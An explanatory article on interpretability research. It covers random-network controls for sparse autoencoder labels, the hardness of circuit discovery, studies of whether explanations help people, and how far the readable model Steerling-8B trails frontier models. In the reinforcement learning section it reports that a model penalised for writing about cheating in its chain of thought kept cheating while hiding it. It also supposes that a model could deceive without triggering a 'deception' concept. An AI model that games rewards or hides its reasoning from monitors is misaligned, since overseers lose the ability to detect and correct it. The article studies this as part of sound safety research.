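Labels for sparse autoencoder features usually get a weaker test, which measures how well a language model can use them to guess where each feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues checked whether good scores on this test show that a network has learned anything, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers, keeping each matrix's average and spread. Then they trained autoencoders on the activations of the original and randomised models and compared 100 features from each.

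In many settings the scores were similar, especially for the larger models. The scores fell to about chance when the researchers instead gave the trained network fresh random noise for every token, so that a word had no consistent representation. A plausible explanation is that the text provides much of the structure. The word "rugby" is rare and always starts from the same vector, and a random network preserves enough of this for an autoencoder to find a "rugby" feature.

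In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in these activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

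On real language models, they compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which important parts stayed at or near their random starting values:

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions predict activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One of the most successful partly random versions could turn each feature's direction up to 37 degrees from its starting point. This is a fair amount of freedom in a space with thousands of dimensions, so that version may have learned some real features.

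Neither set of experiments shows that the features found in trained models are illusions. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may well capture learned computation that these scores fail to detect. They also found that features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers, as one would expect of features for more abstract ideas. The results also don't undermine findings that rest on interventions, such as the planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But an average label score is weak evidence unless researchers report the same score for a random control.

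### What the mathematics rules out

Better tests may still leave several explanations standing. Suppose a network reports whether exactly one of two switches, a and b, is on. Each switch is 1 or 0, and the network says yes if its output is above 0.5:

output = [ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)] + [ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)]

The first bracket counts the switches that are on and resets the count to zero if both are. The second checks for a without b, or b without a. Each bracket alone gives the right answer for every setting, so two researchers could report different circuits and algorithms, each with a perfect sufficiency score. Deleting one bracket would reveal the duplicate here, because the network would still work. Researchers who listed every candidate explanation for very small networks trained on logical functions found cases that were harder to resolve. Many circuits reproduced the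 same network, single circuits had multiple interpretations, and several algorithms passed tests based on interventions.

Finding good explanations can also take an infeasible amount of computing. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied networks made only of MLP layers. They proved that finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output is NP-hard, even for a single input. Unless the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP is false, no method can do this for every network in a time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. The problem remains hard for shallow networks and under several standard kinds of approximation. Finding a circuit that works for all possible inputs is even harder.

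These are worst-case results, so they don't show that every real network is this difficult, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far gives little reason for optimism. They also leave several useful things possible:

- Checking a proposed circuit on a given input is quick, even when finding the smallest one isn't. Software for solving hard logic puzzles, which often works well in practice, might help with the search too.
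- A researcher can efficiently find a circuit that works and contains at least one part it can't do without. One way is to delete neurons one by one until the answer changes, then put the last one back. The circuit may still contain many unnecessary neurons.
- Testing every combination of removals is feasible for a small group of parts. Twenty parts have about a million combinations, which a computer can run through for a small network.

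*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has the related aim of discovering circuits automatically with provable guarantees. Such a guarantee covers only the inputs and interventions in its mathematical statement, so someone still has to decide whether those are the ones that matter.

### Do readable models help people?

A true explanation can still be useless to its reader. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in experiments with 3,800 participants, published in 2021. Participants saw details of New York apartments, guessed the price a simple model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The model used either two or eight inputs, and participants saw either its full workings or only its output.

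People who could see how the two-input model worked were better at guessing its predictions, but they didn't follow them more closely. Seeing a model's workings also made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, such as an inflated price for a small apartment with an unusual number of bathrooms. The researchers suspected that information overload was the cause.

That result may differ from the pneumonia case, where a readable model exposed a dangerous pattern, because the people involved had different tasks. Caruana and colleagues were experts looking for faults in a model before anyone used it. The participants were ordinary people pricing one apartment after another, and the numbers on the screen may have distracted them from the apartment itself. A readable model might therefore be valuable to an auditor but a slight hindrance to someone who uses it every day.

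In 2022 Julien Colin and colleagues asked 1,150 people to learn to predict image classifiers' decisions from pictures that highlighted the areas that influenced each decision. The highlighting helped in some tasks, including one where the classifier relied on a misleading background, but not on a broader set of photographs. The usual automatic scores for such explanations did poorly at predicting which ones helped people.

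The same year, Sunnie Kim and colleagues ran experiments with nearly 1,000 participants. Some of them judged classifiers that, like those from Rudin's group, compare parts of a picture with training examples. People's judgments of which parts looked alike often differed from the classifiers' matches. Participants who were shown an explanation also tended to believe the classifier's prediction, even when it was wrong.

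A 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in which people made decisions with AI help. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations, and explanations from the AI made no significant difference. Most of this research used simple models or short explanations, and the participants had little training. It therefore provides little evidence about whether an engineer with a week to study a circuit diagram of a language model could predict how the model will fail, and few controlled studies have tested this.

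Researchers mostly report stand-ins for understanding, such as circuit size, sparsity and label quality, which are easier to measure but can improve when understanding does not. Zero ablation can shrink a circuit without making it more faithful, random networks can score well on labels, and a well-labelled concept can still suffer from leakage. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) observes that most studies use ad hoc evaluations, which makes it hard to measure progress or compare methods. The field still has no agreed measure of how well someone understands a network, so a claim that one model is ten times more interpretable than another means little unless researchers say what they counted and what a reader can now predict or repair.

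## How far behind the strongest models are the readable ones?

Researchers can't yet measure how well people understand a network, but they can measure how far a readable model falls behind a conventional one. They may report how much higher its loss is after the same amount of training compute, how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss, or how many points lower it scores on benchmarks. The gap can look small on one of these measures and large on another.

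### Three ways to state the cost

Suppose an ordinary model trained with C operations has a loss of

L = 1.7 + (C / 10²⁰)^(−0.15)

which is close to the curve DeepMind fitted to its Chinchilla models. Suppose also that a readable model's loss is always 0.05 higher.

| Training compute | Ordinary model's loss | Readable model's loss | Compute an ordinary model needs to match the readable one |
|---|---|---|---|
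| 10²⁰ | 2.70 | 2.75 | 72% as much |
| 10²³ | 2.05 | 2.10 | 42% |
| 10²⁶ | 1.83 | 1.88 | 11% |

The loss penalty for readability stays the same as models grow, but making up for it takes more compute, because each further improvement in loss requires more compute than the last. A gap of 0.05 takes little compute to close in a small model and a great deal in a large one.

Benchmarks can give a third answer, because they also depend on the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. In Anthropic's figures, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities. In the same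 figures, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 to o3's 149. A readable model could therefore match an ordinary one's loss and still be much less capable without the later training.

### Guide Labs' sweep

The best evidence on how the gap changes with model size comes from Guide Labs, the company behind Steerling-8B. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* compares four families of models: a standard transformer that predicts the next token, a diffusion model like Steerling, and a version of each with the concept layer added. For each family, the company trained models of four to six sizes at each of four compute budgets. On a fixed budget, a larger model trains on less text, so models that are too large or too small do worse. A curve fitted to the results gives the best size for that budget and the loss it reaches.

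Guide Labs concluded that the concept layer adds a small offset to the loss that doesn't grow with scale. The compute budgets in the sweep run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Guide Labs describes the sweep as covering three orders of magnitude, which is true only if Steerling itself is included. The ordinary models stop at 10²⁰ operations and the readable ones start at 10¹⁹, so the two can be compared directly over a factor of only ten.

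The company's announcement says the readable models improve at the same rate as the ordinary ones. The fitted curves are a little different:

| Family | Fall in loss from ten times the compute | Estimated loss with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 13% | 1.86 |
| Next-token with concepts | 15% | 1.19 |
| Diffusion | 11% | 2.66 |
| Diffusion with concepts | 15% | 1.94 |

Guide Labs attributes the readable models' steeper curves to the list of concepts, which is the same length for every model. The concept layer holds 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and about 4% in Steerling, so the handicap it imposes shrinks as the models grow. This explanation is more plausible than a literal reading of the numbers, which would have models with concepts eventually overtake ordinary ones. The sweep is good evidence against a penalty that grows quickly at these sizes, but weaker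 evidence that the penalty has settled at a fixed value.

Guide Labs also used the small runs to forecast the loss of Steerling, which took about 250 times the compute of the largest small run. The forecast of 2.61 was fairly accurate for such a long extrapolation. The actual loss was 2.72, and a simpler fit predicted 2.25. But an error of 0.11 matters when the aim is to measure a small penalty, because at the rate loss fell in the small runs, lowering it by that much would take nearly 1.8 times the compute.

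By the paper's formula, the concept layer's arithmetic takes only about 3% of Steerling's training compute, not counting the work of labelling over a trillion tokens. Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts, but each named concept needs two vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a million of them would add 8.2 billion parameters, about as many as the rest of the model has. Guide Labs could compress the vectors, as it already does for the concepts Steerling learned on its own, but in a trial with smaller models that compression lowered the concepts' share of each prediction from about 90% to 80%.

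### Do larger models become more readable?

Guide Labs tracked four measures of interpretability across the sweep, and all four improved with compute in both kinds of model. It then forecast them for Steerling:

| Measure | Better if | Forecast | Steerling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting named concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and discovered concepts | Lower | 2.19 | 1.55 |
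| Share of the prediction that comes from concepts | Higher | 0.919 | 0.876 |
| Match between a concept's name and the words it favours (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The trend is noisy, and the fitted curves explain 50% to 73% of the variation. More training didn't always help within a single run. In the last third of Steerling's main training, the overlap between named and discovered concepts rose sharply. Guide Labs blamed changes it had scheduled for that stage, whose effect hadn't shown up in its small trials. A later stage of training repaired some of the damage.

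The first three measures are close to what Guide Labs' training losses reward, so they predictably improve with more training. Removing the residual guarantees that the share reaches 100%, even if nobody understands the model any better.

The match between names and words is better evidence, because no loss directly rewarded it during the main training. The later steering practice rewarded something similar by training each concept to favour its most characteristic words, but the score rose only from 3.73 to 3.77. The Mistral model that had named the concepts was again the judge, so an independent judge would make the result more convincing.

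None of the four measures covers the layers before the concept layer. The smallest model in the sweep has six layers and Steerling has 32. A larger model can therefore improve on every measure while the part of its computation that nobody can follow gets longer. The results support only the claim that the concept layer still works as models grow.

### Scores against ordinary models

Guide Labs compared Steerling with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. The benchmarks include MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects on which guessing scores 25%, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

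| Model | Training compute | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2× | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16× | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |

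The company says Steerling comes within about 10% of these models on average and beats those trained on comparable budgets. Steerling does beat Llama 2 and DeepSeek, but LLaDA, another diffusion model trained with about twice the compute, scores ten points higher.

Steerling's lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K. Without that test its average is 52.9, against 54.0 for Llama 2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek. Steerling scored only 14.0 on GSM8K before a final stage of training that added an eighth more text, much of it maths and code. The same stage raised its MMLU score from 29.8 to 46.4, partly because Guide Labs masked fewer of the words in each passage. Changes in data and training method can therefore move the scores by more than the gaps the table is meant to show. Comparing Steerling with an ordinary model trained on the same data with the same compute would show much more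 clearly how far the concepts lower its scores.

### The distance to the frontier

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token. For Steerling this gives

6 × 8×10⁹ × 1.35×10¹² ≈ 6.5 × 10²²

Guide Labs also counts attention and the concept layer, and gets 7.6 × 10²². By the rule of thumb, training Steerling took about a fifth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

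Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to a statement by Kaplan reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That is at most about 1,500 times Steerling's compute. Anthropic added that many of the models used "considerably less", so for those the factor is well below 1,500. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The factor may be higher for the largest models, since a commenter on the same post notes that "most" doesn't rule out Claude Mythos and Fable having used more than 10²⁶.

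Compute is only a rough guide to capability. Steerling scores slightly higher on MMLU than GPT-3, which got about 44%, because training data and methods have improved since 2020. GPT-4 scored about 86% in 2023, and current models are far stronger. Anthropic's methods are presumably more efficient than Guide Labs', so matching Claude with Steerling's recipe would probably take more compute than Claude did.

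### Reinforcement learning and agents

The strongest models also go through large amounts of reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks that take many steps, such as writing software. Steerling has had nothing comparable. Guide Labs released a base model in February, which is trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. The company's technical paper says that Steerling's training stops at supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and leaves rewards and agents for future work. The other readable designs are further behind. OpenAI trained its sparse models to predict Python code, and Backpacks learned to predict ordinary text.

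Ordinary mixtures of experts are a partial exception. Companies do train them with reinforcement learning, and researchers have found many of their neurons easy to describe. But nobody designed them to be readable, and nobody can follow how their parts work together.

Nobody knows whether Steerling's concepts would keep their meanings under heavy reinforcement learning. A reward depends on the result, so training could change what a concept encodes without changing its label. Guide Labs suggests defining rewards in terms of the concepts, so that training also targets the concepts a model uses to make decisions. But when OpenAI penalised a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought, the model learned to cheat without writing about it. A penalty on a "deception" concept might similarly teach a model to deceive people without activating the concept.

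### Why the gap exists

Readable models may lag behind because readability inherently requires more compute or reduces performance. A network that can't use superposition should lose some capacity. OpenAI's sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of ordinary ones, and Guide Labs' small models did worse without an unlabelled residual. The Rashomon set, the many models that perform almost equally well on a task, gives some hope that readable models exist among them, but nobody has shown this for language. The evidence so far fits a penalty, in compute or performance, that depends on how much of the computation people can read. Steerling's concept layer has a small penalty and explains the last step, while OpenAI's sparse weights have a very large one and expose some of the mechanism. With so few designs to compare, this pattern could still be an accident of the methods people have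 tried.

Sparse models are slow partly because GPUs are much faster at dense arithmetic, but OpenAI's researchers doubt that specially designed chips would let these models catch up. Hardware doesn't explain why Steerling is behind, since it uses dense arithmetic and Guide Labs trained it on ordinary GPUs.

Low investment is the best explanation for Steerling's distance from the frontier. Its main training run used 320 Nvidia A100 GPUs for about 21 days, or 161,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $320,000. Anthropic spent close to $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, Anthropic spends $320,000 in about four minutes. The comparison is uneven because Anthropic's total includes running its models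 for customers, while the Steerling figure leaves out staff, data and earlier experiments. Even so, a concept layer that takes 3% of the arithmetic can't account for a difference of this size.

More money might not be enough to build a readable model at the frontier. Guide Labs argues from its scaling curves that such a model is feasible, but training one with 10²⁶ operations would take about 1,300 times the compute of the largest model it has trained. The company's small trials also failed to reveal the excessive masking and the growing overlap between concepts that appeared in Steerling. Knowing how much the leading companies spend on readable designs would also help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies allocate their compute, which could show this if the categories are detailed enough.

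Companies may also invest little in readability because competition rewards capability first. The evidence is indirect. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though its chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but OpenAI also had test results suggesting that Astra behaved better. Even Guide Labs, which sells readability, kept the residual to protect performance and compressed the discovered concepts to save compute. A larger company would face the same choice with more at stake. On the curve at the start of this section, if a company accepted a loss penalty of 0.05 at 10²⁶ operations, a competitor could match its model with about a ninth of the compute. Few companies would accept that unless customers or regulators valued readability enough to make up for it.
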